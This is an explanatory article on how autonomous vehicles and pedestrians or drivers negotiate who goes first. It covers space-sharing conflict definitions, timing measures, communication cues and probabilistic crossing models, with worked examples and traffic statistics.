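# How autonomous vehicles settle who goes first with pedestrians and human drivers

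## What a space-sharing conflict is and how it is measured

Road users share space by taking turns. Traffic lights, signs and priority rules set much of the order in advance, and people settle the rest on the spot, for example at a crossing without lights, where two lanes narrow into one, or at a junction that two drivers reach together. An autonomous vehicle has to take turns too. The term means a vehicle whose software does all the driving within its permitted area and conditions, which is Level 4 on the automation scale of the engineering standards body SAE International. Such a vehicle has to estimate what the people around it intend, have a rule for when to go and when to yield, and move in a way that lets those people tell which it is doing.

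A pedestrian is standing at the kerb of a street with no signals or marked crossing nearby, and a car is approaching in the near lane at 50 km/h, 50 m away. The pedestrian wants to cross and the driver wants to continue, so both need to use the part of the lane directly in front of the pedestrian. That area is the conflict space, and the order in which they pass through it is the order of access. If the pedestrian shifts forward, the driver may see this and slow down, and the pedestrian may take the slowing as permission to step out. This is an interaction, because each has changed what they do in response to the other. The geometry and the need for an order are the same when software drives the car.

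### The definition and its five prototypes

Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "space-sharing conflict" in *Defining interactions*. They reviewed work on road encounters from safety engineering, game theory, sociology and linguistics, where each field used its own terms. They concluded that in every encounter described there, road users were settling who would use some region of space first. They defined a space-sharing conflict as an observable situation in which two or more road users appear to intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future.

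Under this definition, road users are in a space-sharing conflict if they seem to want the same space at the same time, even if they are not on course to hit each other. The word "seem" matters because it implies an observer who infers what they want.

There are only so many ways for two paths to meet, and Markkula and colleagues reduce them to five prototypes.

| Prototype | How the paths meet | Example |
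|---|---|---|
| Obstructed path | One road user is in the way of another | A driver comes up behind a slower cyclist |
| Merging paths | Two road users arrive from different directions and continue in the same one | A car joins a motorway from a slip road |
| Crossing paths | The paths cross and then separate | The pedestrian at the kerb and the approaching car |
| Unconstrained head-on paths | Two road users approach each other with room to move aside | Two people walk towards each other on a wide pavement |
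| Constrained head-on paths | Two road users approach each other where only one fits at a time | Two cars meet in a street that parked vehicles have narrowed |

The five prototypes cover all 21 multi-party collision scenarios in a standard American crash typology from 2007. With more than two road users, one scene can include several prototypes. For example, a driver who pulls out of a side street while a pedestrian crosses its entrance has a crossing conflict with the pedestrian and a merging conflict with traffic on the main road. Settling one conflict may disrupt the timing of the other.

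### Conflict without a collision course

Road safety engineers had an earlier concept of conflict. At a 1977 workshop in Oslo, they defined a traffic conflict as a situation in which road users come so close in space and time that a collision is imminent unless someone changes their movement. In the traffic conflict technique, which developed around that definition, observers grade encounters by severity, from undisturbed passages to accidents. Collisions at any one junction are rare, so engineers count the much more frequent near-collisions to learn something about the junction without waiting years for people to get hurt.

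The technique requires a collision course, though, and the pedestrian at the kerb is not on one. If both continue as they are, the car drives past a person who is standing still. If the pedestrian steps out promptly, they are across before the car arrives, so there is still no collision course. The whole encounter could pass without a traffic conflict in the 1977 sense, even though the pedestrian has been judging the car throughout and the driver may have been ready to brake. People who worked with the technique noticed this problem and used the term "potential conflict" to acknowledge that drivers sometimes interact without a collision course. But Svensson's 1998 definition of an interaction, one of the few from that tradition, again required a collision course. A space-sharing conflict requires only that one could arise, depending on what the people involved do next.

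A situation can also meet the 1977 definition of a conflict without being a space-sharing conflict. When one car approaches a red light while another crosses on green, they may be on a collision course for a few seconds, which can count as a conflict by the letter of that definition. But it isn't a space-sharing conflict, because hardly anyone watching would infer that both drivers intend to be in the middle of the junction at the same time when one of them is about to stop for the light.

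The difference affects when an autonomous vehicle starts to respond. Software that checks only for collision courses would treat a person at the kerb as a stationary object until they stepped off the pavement. By then, the car would have lost part of the 3.6 seconds it had to respond.

### What the observer can know

Intentions are invisible, so whether a space-sharing conflict exists depends on who is looking and what they can see. Markkula and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who walks towards the road while focused on a phone. The driver of an oncoming car sees the phone and finds the conflict obvious, but the pedestrian has not seen the car and is unaware of any conflict. A bystander who thinks the pedestrian may have noticed the car and may be about to stop would call it a potential conflict. Only an observer who knew what everyone was thinking could say which of them was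 right.

Two analysts can watch the same video and count different numbers of conflicts, and an engineer would usually prefer a quantity that does not depend on who is measuring. Markkula and colleagues defend this dependence on the grounds that road users themselves have only partial information and act on it. A driver who suspects that a pedestrian might step out has to respond to that suspicion, whether or not it is correct. The argument seems right for describing behaviour, but it does not solve the problem of disagreement between annotators.

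By the same reasoning, a conflict ends for a given observer once that observer no longer believes the parties are trying to use the same space at the same time. Somebody may have changed their behavior, or the observer may have learned more, as when a pedestrian turns to greet a friend and it becomes clear that they were never going to cross. An autonomous vehicle is one of the observers, with its own sensors and blind spots. It can therefore resolve some conflicts by gathering more information, and it will sometimes brake for conflicts that exist only in its own estimate.

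### When an encounter is not an interaction

A space-sharing conflict can exist without an interaction. Markkula and colleagues define interactive behaviour as behaviour that would have been different, or would not have occurred, without the conflict. An interaction requires at least two road users to behave this way over the same conflict. If a pedestrian waits at the kerb and a driver passes at an unchanged speed, showing no sign of noticing them, only the pedestrian has adapted, so the encounter is not an interaction.

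A harder case is one in which the driver saw the pedestrian early on but deliberately kept looking straight ahead to show that the car would not stop. The car's trajectory is identical to that of a driver who never saw the pedestrian, but this encounter is an interaction because the driver behaved differently in response to the pedestrian. Brake lights and rough trajectories are enough to classify many encounters, but in cases like this one a researcher may need to know where the driver was looking.

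The choice of definition affects the measured rate at which drivers give way to pedestrians. The rate is lower if the count includes pedestrians who waited at the kerb for drivers who never noticed them. It is higher if the count includes only cases where the driver and pedestrian adapted to each other, even on the same street and from the same recordings. Neither rate is wrong, but a vehicle tuned to one would mispredict the other.

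Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, apply this definition to encounters between vehicles and derive three requirements from it: at least two parties, influence between them, and a possible clash in space and time. Two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights meet the first requirement but usually not the second, because the lights govern both of them. The paper also defines a *social* interaction, in which each party takes account of the other's actions and likely reactions, exchanges information, and tries to maximise benefits and minimise costs. This definition suits modelling because software can compute costs, but it also assumes a theory of how people make decisions. The sociologist Erving Goffman, whose work Markkula and colleagues draw on, held that much everyday conduct between people is ritual, made up of settled courtesies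 that nobody calculates. A driver who always waves pedestrians across out of habit is interacting with them in the ordinary sense, and the broader definition includes this case whether or not the driver was maximising anything.

### Measuring the encounter in seconds

Engineers grade encounters using a few measures based only on positions and speeds. The example of the pedestrian at the kerb shows how each one works.

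**Time to arrival** is the time a road user needs to reach the conflict space at their present speed, calculated as distance divided by speed. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 m every second, so from 50 m away it arrives in 3.6 s. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s, an ordinary adult pace, takes 2.5 s to cross a lane 3.5 m wide. If they step off at once, they have 1.1 s to spare, but if they hesitate for one second, they have only 0.1 s. Someone who walks at 1.0 m/s takes 3.5 s to cross, so they have only 0.1 s to spare even if they don't hesitate.

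Time to arrival does not account for changes in speed. Suppose the driver brakes steadily so as to stop exactly at the edge of the conflict space. Halfway there, 25 m out, the car is doing about 35 km/h and its time to arrival has fallen to 2.5 s, as if the danger had grown, although the car will never enter the conflict space. Time to arrival can also be the same for cars at very different speeds. A car 30 m away at 30 km/h and a car 80 m away at 80 km/h are both 3.6 s from arriving, but the slower one can stop much more easily.

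**Post-encroachment time** is the time between the first road user leaving the conflict space and the second one entering it. If the pedestrian steps off at once and the driver does nothing, it is the 1.1 s calculated earlier. It is based on what happened rather than a prediction, and an analyst can measure it from video of almost any crossing, but only after the encounter is over.

Post-encroachment time also depends on how the analyst defines the conflict space. The 1.1 s is calculated with the whole lane as the conflict space. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of the lane sweeps only about half of it, and the pedestrian leaves that narrower strip after 1.9 s, so the post-encroachment time of the same crossing becomes 1.7 s. The measure also doesn't capture evasive action. If the driver brakes violently, stops a metre short and waits until the pedestrian has reached the other side, the gap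 is several seconds long and looks like courteous yielding. A pedestrian who lets the car pass and steps out half a second behind it has a post-encroachment time of 0.5 s, less than half that of the pedestrian who crossed in front, but is in no danger because the car is already driving away.

**Time to collision** is the time until two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction. It fits naturally with the 1977 definition and misses the same cases. While the pedestrian stands still, there is no time to collision because the paths never meet. Stepping out does not necessarily produce one either. If the pedestrian steps out 1.6 s after the car was 50 m away, they clear the front of the car by about a tenth of a second (ignoring the width of their body), and the measure still has no value. If they step out at 1.8 s instead, they are on course to be hit, and the time to collision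 at that moment is also 1.8 s. Both encounters would look terrifying from the pavement, but the measure flags the second as urgent and does not register the first.

**Required deceleration** is how hard a car must brake to stop in the distance it has. A car braking evenly from speed v at deceleration a stops in v/a seconds. Its average speed is v/2, so it covers v²/2a metres, and setting that equal to the available distance d gives a = v²/2d. The car at 50 km/h and 50 m needs about 1.9 m/s², which is mild braking. Because distance is speed times time to arrival, required deceleration also equals speed divided by twice the time to arrival. So with the same 3.6 s to arrival, the car at 30 km/h needs 1.2 m/s² to stop and the one at 80 km/h needs 3.1 m/s².

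The formula assumes that braking starts now. Every second of delay uses up 13.9 m, and the requirement climbs faster and faster.

| Delay before braking starts | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50.0 m | 1.9 m/s² |
| 1 s | 36.1 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2 s | 22.2 m | 4.3 m/s² |
| 3 s | 8.3 m | 11.6 m/s² |

Full emergency braking on dry asphalt reaches roughly 8 m/s², so at some point between two and three seconds the driver can no longer resolve the encounter by braking. On a wet road, that point comes sooner. Required deceleration does not account for the road surface, the driver's reaction time, or a van following too closely.

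It can also overstate what is needed, because a driver can yield without stopping. Suppose the pedestrian hesitates for a second and so clears the lane after 3.5 s. To leave a one-second gap, the driver has to arrive at 4.5 s instead of 3.6 s. Braking at 1.2 m/s² from the start is enough, and the car passes at 30 km/h. Much ordinary yielding at crossings probably looks like this.

These measures do not capture what people intend to do. Time to arrival, time to collision and required deceleration extrapolate from present movement, and post-encroachment time describes movement that is already over, but at the kerb people need to know whether somebody is about to move differently. All four measures are the same for a driver who has seen the pedestrian and one who has not, until one of them brakes. They are useful for comparing large numbers of encounters and for setting limits that a vehicle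 should not cross. Taken alone, they are a poor guide to who will go first, which people judge from a much richer set of cues in how others move, look and signal. *Framework for a conflict typology including contributing factors*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues and published by the driverless taxi company Waymo, offers an alternative that includes expectation in the classification. In it, one party to a conflict initiates a surprising action and the other responds to it.

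### Misread intentions and road deaths

Two people can crash when they disagree about who goes first and don't know that they disagree. Markkula and colleagues cite research on fatal intersection crashes in which a key contributing factor was one driver's assumption that the other would yield. They also cite work on dangerous incidents between cars and pedestrians that found similar misunderstandings, including cases where people didn't make clear what they would do next.

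An autonomous vehicle can be too bold, going when the other party has good reason to think it will wait, or too timid. Markkula and colleagues expect excessive caution to cause congestion and frustration. They also link crashes to behaviour that people do not expect, though only the crash records of vehicles on public roads can test that link. Wang and colleagues point out that a vehicle that wavers between yielding and passing confuses everyone around it, which may cause an accident or a traffic jam. They also describe a vehicle that always waits exactly three seconds at a stop sign while other drivers wonder why it isn't moving. The wait is legal, but it misleads people who take a pause as an invitation to go first.

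Many people die on the roads where these encounters take place. In the United States, 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in 2024, 18% of all road deaths, according to *Pedestrians* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) gives a provisional figure of 6,529 for 2025, down 8%, and estimates that cyclist deaths rose 4% to 1,148. For all road users, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts deaths in the first half of 2026 at 16,750, 2.5% fewer than a year earlier.

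Of the pedestrians who died in 2024, 18% were at an intersection, 73% were on stretches of road away from one, and the rest were in places such as driveways, verges and parking lanes. So most died where there was no junction, and presumably often no signal, to show whose turn it was.

Intersections matter more when vehicle occupants are also counted. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) attributes roughly a quarter of US traffic deaths and about half of traffic injuries to them each year. In 2022, the latest year in FHWA's *About Intersection Safety*, intersections, defined to include driveways, accounted for 12,036 of 42,514 deaths. About a third of those deaths, 4,204, involved an intersection with traffic lights, and 1,272 of these involved someone running a red light. Most of the other two thirds occurred where signs, rules and road users themselves determine who goes first.

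These totals show the scale of the problem, but not what share of it comes from misread intentions. In 2024, 76% of the American pedestrians who died were hit in the dark, and in 43% of the fatal pedestrian crashes the driver, the pedestrian or both had been drinking. Great Britain had 409 pedestrian deaths in the same year. *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* lists "ineffective observation" as the most common factor assigned to pedestrians in fatal and serious collisions, meaning that the pedestrian failed to look properly, or looked and failed to see. A pedestrian who never noticed the car cannot have misjudged what its driver was going to do, and if the driver had not noticed the pedestrian either, the two did not interact at all.

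## The cues people use to settle who goes first

A pedestrian at the kerb watches how an approaching car moves and where its driver seems to be looking to judge whether the driver will stop. Now and then, the driver also signals with a wave or a flash of the headlights. Drivers read pedestrians in much the same way.

### Achieving, signalling and requesting

Markkula and colleagues classify these behaviours by their effects. Every road user has two tasks, to move and to perceive. A road user can use a behaviour to accomplish one of these tasks, tell others about it, or ask something of others.

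| | Achieving | Signalling | Requesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Movement** | Determines how the road user moves, as braking does | Gives information about how the road user intends to move | Gives information about how the road user would like others to move |
| **Perception** | Determines what the road user perceives, as turning the head does | Gives information about what the road user perceives | Gives information about what the road user would like others to notice |

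A seventh type, appreciation-signalling, covers thanks and complaints, such as a raised hand or an angry blast of the horn.

Most behaviours belong to more than one type. A driver who slows before a crossing both changes the car's movement and signals an intention to yield. A pedestrian who walks towards a crossing signals an intention to cross, deliberately or not. Requests seldom come alone. For example, a driver who waves somebody across also promises to wait. Markkula and colleagues found no reports of road users making a pure request, though a police officer directing traffic from the pavement could make one.

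The distinction between implicit and explicit communication follows from these types. Implicit communication achieves movement or perception while also signaling or requesting something. Explicit communication only signals or requests something.

| Behaviour | What it achieves | What it tells others | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver brakes early for a pedestrian | Movement | "You can go first" | Implicit |
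| A pedestrian puts a foot on the road | Movement | "I want to cross", and perhaps "slow down" | Implicit |
| A driver creeps forward at a junction to see past a parked van | Movement and perception | "I want to pull out" | Implicit |
| A pedestrian turns to look at a car | Perception | "I have seen you" | Implicit |
| A driver waves a pedestrian across | Neither | "Go ahead, I will wait" | Explicit |
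| A pedestrian raises a hand after crossing | Neither | "Thank you" | Explicit |

Many researchers group eye contact with hand waves as an explicit signal, as *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) does, but under this definition it is implicit because it requires looking. An autonomous vehicle usually has no equivalent because its sensors do not visibly turn towards what they detect, so its implicit communication comes only from how it moves.

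### What people read from movement

**Time to arrival and speed.** A car's distance, speed and time to arrival all affect when pedestrians cross. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) cites studies of how pedestrians turn these quantities into visual cues. One such cue is how fast the car's image grows, which is roughly the car's width times its speed, divided by the square of its distance. If two cars are both 1.8 m wide and 3.6 seconds away, the image of one 30 m away at 30 km/h grows by about 1 degree per second, while the image of one 80 m away at 80 km/h grows by less than 0.4. A pedestrian judging by image growth alone would think the faster car less urgent, although it is much harder to stop.

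Speed also helps predict whether a driver will yield. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Drivers Much More Likely to Yield to Pedestrians on 20 MPH Streets* (2015) reports a Boston study of crosswalks without signals, where drivers travelling at about 20 mph were nearly four times as likely to yield as drivers at 40 mph.

**Onset and strength of braking.** Pedestrians feel comfortable and set off sooner when a car slows early and brakes lightly, according to *Not all explicit cues help communicate*. Much of this is due to timing. A driver going 50 km/h who starts braking evenly 50 m before the stopping point slows to 43 km/h after one second. A driver who waits two seconds and then brakes at 4.3 m/s² stops in the same place, but for those two seconds the car looks like one that is not going to stop.

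**Stopping distance and short-stopping.** A driver can also brake harder or stop earlier than necessary, which encourages the other person to go. If the driver at 50 m aims to stop 10 m before the conflict space, the deceleration rises from 1.9 to 2.4 m/s², and the car stops after 5.8 seconds instead of 7.2. A pedestrian who waits for the car to stop can then cross 1.4 seconds sooner. Studies disagree on how many pedestrians wait. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) cites two studies in which pedestrians tended to wait for a full stop and two in which they often crossed before it.

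In late 2017, Lee and colleagues observed 701 interactions between pedestrians and vehicles at six sites without traffic lights in Leeds, Athens and Munich, where the speed limit was mostly 50 km/h. One observer followed the pedestrian and another the vehicle. At the five sites where drivers had priority, 20% of drivers slowed for the pedestrian and 10% stopped, so slowing without stopping is evidently a normal way to yield.

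**Priority assertion.** Drivers speed up or refuse to slow to show that they will go first. In the same observations, 75 of the 701 vehicles accelerated and 263 kept their pace. At a place in Munich where people crossed away from any marked crossing, 6 of 25 vehicles accelerated and none slowed for the pedestrian. Some of those drivers may only have been pulling away in traffic. Neither roadside observers nor pedestrians can see a driver's motive, but the pedestrian has to wait either way.

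A car's position within its lane is another cue. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, summarise an experiment by Yang and colleagues that linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator. Drivers moved sideways away from the pedestrian when they were not going to yield, and towards the pedestrian when they were. A car that moves over slightly to give someone room may therefore be about to pass.

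**A pedestrian's step or lean.** Markkula and colleagues list signs that earlier researchers had recorded, including leaning forward, moving slightly towards the road and putting a foot on the carriageway. But about 39% of the pedestrians at the Leeds junction and 38% in Athens never stopped before crossing, so drivers had only their walking to judge by. In a virtual-reality experiment by Theisen and colleagues, participants walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. Early in the encounter, head movements were the main sign that they intended to cross, and later the main sign was walking speed.

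**Position and speed at a merge.** Drivers changing lanes rely on similar information. Felbel and colleagues asked drivers on German motorways to describe their lane changes aloud. Of the cues the drivers mentioned, 42% were implicit, such as speed and sideways drift, 45% concerned context, such as the spacing between vehicles, and only 13% were explicit, such as indicators. Drivers often drift towards the line before they indicate, so the driver behind may first notice a lane change from the position of the car ahead.

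### How often people use explicit signals

Pedestrians and drivers rarely signal explicitly on ordinary city streets, and the best available evidence comes from Lee and colleagues. In their study, no driver sounded a horn and two flashed their lights. The observers could see the driver's hands in 475 cases and recorded a gesture in 19 of them. Of 700 pedestrians, 38 gestured, while 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle.

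In *Road user interactions in a shared space setting* (2020), Uttley, Lee and colleagues used a similar method in the car park of Leeds railway station, where vehicles generally stayed below 25 km/h and there was no clear rule for who went first. They recorded 66 encounters between a pedestrian and a driver and 124 between two drivers.

| Cue | City streets, pedestrian and driver | Car park, pedestrian and driver | Car park, two drivers |
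|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's hand gesture | 19 of 475 | 6 of 52 | 10 of 105 |
| Pedestrian's hand gesture | 38 of 700 | 17% of 66 | Does not apply |
| Horn | 0 of 697 | Included in the total below | 1 of 124 |
| Headlight flash | 2 of 697 | Included in the total below | 3 of 124 |
| Any signal from the vehicle, including indicators | Not counted | 11% of 66 | 33% of 124 |

Gestures were about three times as common in the car park as on the streets. The car park had both slower speeds and less clear priority, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The indicator was the only explicit signal drivers gave each other with any regularity, in 23% of encounters.

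Signals between drivers also seemed to affect who gave way. When one driver signalled, the other kept the same speed in 36% of cases, compared with 55% without a signal. The statistical evidence for this difference is borderline, and it could partly reflect that drivers who indicate may already be turning across someone's path.

These studies probably undercount the subtler signals. Lee and colleagues tried to record eye contact but dropped the category after pilot trials because observers could not tell for certain when it happened. They questioned 144 pedestrians straight after crossing. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver, and 27% of pedestrians said they had used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross.

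The reported share of pedestrians who gesture also depends on what counts as a gesture. Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, cite work by Rasouli and colleagues in which under 2% of pedestrians used explicit gestures. Uttley and colleagues cite 15% from the same research group, with nods included.

### Does eye contact matter?

Driver handbooks in California and Arizona advise pedestrians to make eye contact with approaching drivers, but often they can't. *Eye Contact between Pedestrians and Drivers* reports that in representative lighting more than 90% of people could not tell from 15 m away where a driver was looking, and could not see the driver at all from 30 m. A car at 25 mph covers 15 m in 1.3 seconds, about half the time an adult needs to cross one lane, so the pedestrian should already have decided by the time the driver's eyes are visible. At 10 km/h the car takes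 5.4 seconds to cover the same distance, which leaves time to look, understand and act.

Drivers can see a pedestrian's face more easily, since no windscreen hides it. Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015) observed 2,560 drivers at four crosswalks. When the waiting pedestrian stared at the driver, 67.7% stopped, compared with 55.1% when the pedestrian did not stare. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings*, the researchers suggest that drivers may take a stare as an order to stop, or that a moment of contact makes strangers friendlier.

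In Beijing, Ren and colleagues (2016) ran a similar test on a two-lane road with a 40 km/h limit. Their assistants stood at the roadside without crossing and looked either at the driver or just above the car. *Analysis of the Influence of Pedestrians' eye Contact on Drivers' Comfort Boundary* reports that eye contact significantly affected the cars' speed.

An experiment at two other crossings seems to contradict this, because cars went more slowly when the pedestrian looked straight ahead and ignored them. In the car park observations, 15 of 23 drivers slowed without stopping when the pedestrian did not look towards them. When the pedestrian did look, 12 of 43 slowed without stopping, 16 stopped and 15 kept their speed. Uttley and colleagues think that a look prompts the driver to make a clear decision, while a driver who gets no look is unsure and therefore cautious. If so, looking would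 lead to more stops but could also raise the average speed, which may explain the conflicting results. In the car park, looking had no detectable effect on who went first.

Pedestrians use a driver's gaze as well as the car's movement to judge whether it is safe to cross. In *The effect of drivers’ eye contact on pedestrians’ perceived safety*, participants pressed a key when they felt safe to cross in front of a car. Eye contact raised the share of key presses from 31% to 50%, but the car's motion had a stronger effect. Participants found eye contact natural when the car was braking and counterintuitive when it was driving off.

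### Gestures and deadlocks

Street counts show that gestures are rare, but they can have a large effect on whether drivers yield. In an American experiment at ten crosswalks without signals, cited by Uttley and colleagues, drivers gave way to pedestrians 12% of the time on average, and up to 45% of the time when the pedestrian extended an arm or raised a hand. A later study in Oklahoma City, summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, found that both gestures increased yielding at all three crosswalks it tested. The pedestrians in these experiments gestured on instruction, so the results show how drivers respond to gestures but not how often pedestrians make them.

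A raised hand can be hard to interpret. According to earlier research compiled by Mahdi and colleagues, a hand raised overhead commonly means "stop," while one raised to head height means thanks or hello. They trained a classifier on 180 videos of people making gestures. Using only body position, it was right 83% of the time and tended to confuse "stop" with thanks and greetings. Adding the speed and acceleration of the hands increased accuracy to 87%, since people wave hello faster than they hold up a hand to stop a car.

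*Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) examined recordings of everyday driving in which drivers yielded to pedestrians. Gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones. Drivers gestured to sort out the right of way, and pedestrians mostly to thank drivers.

Deadlocks are the clearest case where gestures and looks matter. In Germany, drivers at junctions without signs give way to traffic from the right. If four cars arrive together, one on each arm, every driver has somebody on the right, so all of them must wait. Movement cues don't help either, because all four cars are stationary. One driver has to creep forward or wave another through. Mahdi and colleagues consider gestures and looks necessary in such situations. The low overall counts of these signals are weak evidence about deadlocks,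 which make up a small share of encounters.

### How the setting changes what a cue means

**Priority rules.** At the zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians have priority, 73% of drivers slowed for the pedestrian, compared with 20% at the five other sites. If a car has not yet begun to slow, a pedestrian can therefore infer that it probably will soon at the zebra crossing, but probably won't at the other sites.

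A painted crossing does not guarantee that pedestrians go first. Uttley and colleagues cite a 1998 study of a Swedish zebra crossing on a 50 km/h road, where pedestrians went first in only 5% of encounters. In observations at 37 busy intersections in India, pedestrians went first in 54% of encounters.

**Road layout.** Road markings also change who adapts to whom. MIT AgeLab's *Interdependence of driver and pedestrian behavior in naturalistic roadway behavior* reports that drivers and pedestrians influence each other where there is no marked crossing. At marked crossings without a signal, drivers appear to respond to the pedestrian. In American recordings that Lee and Domeyer also summarise, Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in both directions in 60% of encounters, usually near the beginning. Exchanges while moving were least common at zebra crossings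 and stop signs, where there was less to negotiate.

Layout also matters between drivers and cyclists. Zhang and Theisen found that under the German priority-to-the-right rule, people gave up their priority more often when they were turning right, when they arrived later, or when the other road user was already near the middle of the road. Cyclists disregarded the rule more often than drivers did.

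The same signal can have opposite meanings. Markkula and colleagues list headlight flashes as a way to say "I am going first" or "you go first", or to demand that a slower car ahead speed up. The meaning of a horn also depends on local custom. Uttley and colleagues note that it expresses anger in some countries and is often a friendly greeting in China, while drivers in southern Europe may sound it as they accelerate into a gap.

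The designer Don Norman wrote in 1992 that drivers in Mexico City avoided eye contact at roundabouts because a driver who had visibly seen you could be expected to give way. De Winter, Onkhar and Dodou (2025), in *Cross-national differences in drivers’ eye contact and traffic violations*, tested this by showing 3,857 people in 20 countries a picture of a chaotic roundabout. Countries differed more in drivers' reasons for making or avoiding eye contact than in how often drivers said they made it. Mexican respondents tended to avoid it to reduce tension, though many also said they made it to assert their right of way. Respondents in richer countries such as the United States often thought it unnecessary. The survey only partly supports Norman because it recorded what people said about a picture, while he was describing what drivers did in the 1950s.

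When researchers compare cities, a difference in age can look like a difference in culture. Lee and colleagues found that pedestrians in Athens were more likely than those in Leeds or Munich to report using eye contact. But the Leeds respondents, who were questioned next to the university, were 22 years old on average and mostly women, while the Athens respondents were 42 on average and mostly men. The study therefore cannot show whether the difference comes from city, age or sex.

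Age also affects which gaps a pedestrian can use, because slower walkers need longer ones. An older person who stays at the kerb may have understood what the car is doing and still want to cross. A driver who takes the wait as an invitation to continue will often be right that the car goes first but wrong to assume that the person doesn't want to cross.

The same cue works better for pedestrians in groups. In the car park, drivers went first in 13 of 48 encounters with a lone pedestrian and in none of 18 with a group. Hübner and colleagues found in virtual reality that participants crossed earlier and more confidently when others crossed with them. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb may therefore be following others without having judged the car.

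## Modelling a pedestrian who crosses in front of a vehicle

An autonomous vehicle has to predict whether and when a pedestrian at the kerb will step out. Models base this prediction on cues such as distance, speed and braking. The simplest estimate only the probability that a pedestrian will cross in a particular gap in traffic. More elaborate models also predict when the pedestrian sets off, how fast they walk and how the driver responds, but they need more assumptions and are harder to test.

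### Gap acceptance as a yes-or-no choice

Gap acceptance means going in front of a road user who is not yielding, because there seems to be enough time. Mansour Khaki and Mohammadnazar (2021), in *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks*, studied it at a crossing without signals in Tehran. They filmed three lanes of traffic for 90 minutes on a weekday afternoon. The 277 pedestrians they recorded faced 1,359 gaps and accepted 760 of them.

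They fitted a logistic model, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes. It adds up weighted factors to give a score U and converts the score into a probability P:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. The table applies the published weights to the pedestrian at the kerb, who walks at 1.4 m/s and sees a car 3.6 s away. It assumes the pedestrian is alone, has waited 5 s while other cars passed, is willing to cross lane by lane, and faces average traffic for the Tehran site.

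| Factor | Weight | Value here | Contribution to U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −14.153 | | −14.15 |
| Gap, in seconds | 2.021 | 3.6 | 7.28 |
| Driver yields (0 or 1) | 1.854 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking speed, in m/s | 1.817 | 1.4 | 2.54 |
| Lane, from 1 (nearest) to 3 | 1.593 | 1 | 1.59 |
| Traffic, in vehicles per second per lane | 4.846 | 0.46 | 2.23 |
| First gap after arriving (0 or 1) | 1.158 | 0 | 0 |
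| Crosses lane by lane (0 or 1) | 0.797 | 1 | 0.80 |
| In a group (0 or 1) | −0.604 | 0 | 0 |
| Time already waited, in seconds | −0.089 | 5 | −0.45 |

The contributions add up to −0.16, which gives a 46% chance that the pedestrian crosses. With one second less the chance is 10%, and with one second more it is 87%. The model was right for 92% of the gaps the researchers had set aside to check it.

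If the driver yields, the chance that the pedestrian crosses rises from 46% to 84%, the same effect as adding 0.9 s to the gap (1.854 / 2.021 = 0.92). Pedestrians also respond to how early and how hard a car brakes, but the model codes yielding as 1 whether the driver eases off slightly or has nearly stopped.

Some weights are hard to interpret as causes. The negative weight on waiting time seems to mean that people become more cautious the longer they wait, but it could also arise because cautious people turn down more gaps and so wait longer. The model cannot separate changes in one person's patience from differences between people.

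The weights may not hold elsewhere either. Vehicle speed had no detectable effect in Tehran once the model included the gap in seconds. In the data behind *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023), pedestrians accepted a gap of the same duration more often when the cars were faster, possibly because the image of a faster car grows more slowly, as described earlier. In *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026), a virtual-reality study of people crossing in front of autonomous vehicles in a port, participants accepted smaller gaps under time pressure and wanted larger ones in rain, in fog or in front of bigger vehicles.

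The logistic model also does not predict when the pedestrian sets off. The pedestrian in the example has 1.1 s to spare, so setting off a second later would leave only 0.1 s.

### Evidence that builds up to a decision

Evidence accumulation models predict the moment of departure as well as the choice. They come from laboratory psychology, where they explain how long people take to make simple judgements. The idea is that the brain collects noisy evidence for an action and acts when the total reaches a boundary. In the most common version, the drift–diffusion model, the evidence D changes in each short interval dt by

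dD = v dt + σ dW

Here v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence arrives, and σ dW is random noise. The model also has a starting point, which can favour one choice, and a non-decision time, which covers seeing the car and moving the legs.

Suppose the car is 3.6 s away, the boundary is 1 unit, the drift is 2 units per second and the non-decision time is 0.3 s. The pedestrian then sets off after 0.8 s on average and gets across with 0.3 s to spare. If the evidence is half as strong, the average delay rises to 1.3 s, which leaves too little time to cross before the car arrives. Because of the noise, the same pedestrian facing the same car will sometimes set off early and sometimes late, as real people do.

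In traffic, the drift changes while the pedestrian is deciding. The time to arrival of a car at constant speed falls by one second every second. If the driver brakes steadily to stop exactly at the conflict space, it falls by only half a second every second, and if the car will stop short, it falls even more slowly. A pedestrian sensitive to this rate can detect yielding before the car has slowed much. Several models make the drift depend on both the time to arrival and its rate of change.

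In *Knowing When to Move*, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply these models to traffic, six of them about pedestrians crossing. In one of the six, Pekkanen and colleagues found that distance provided evidence beyond that from time to arrival and its rate of change. A light on the car signalling that it would yield acted like a fixed boost to the evidence. In another, Ma and colleagues modelled people crossing under mental load. The best explanation was that load weakened their response to the evidence, and recordings of brain activity supported this.

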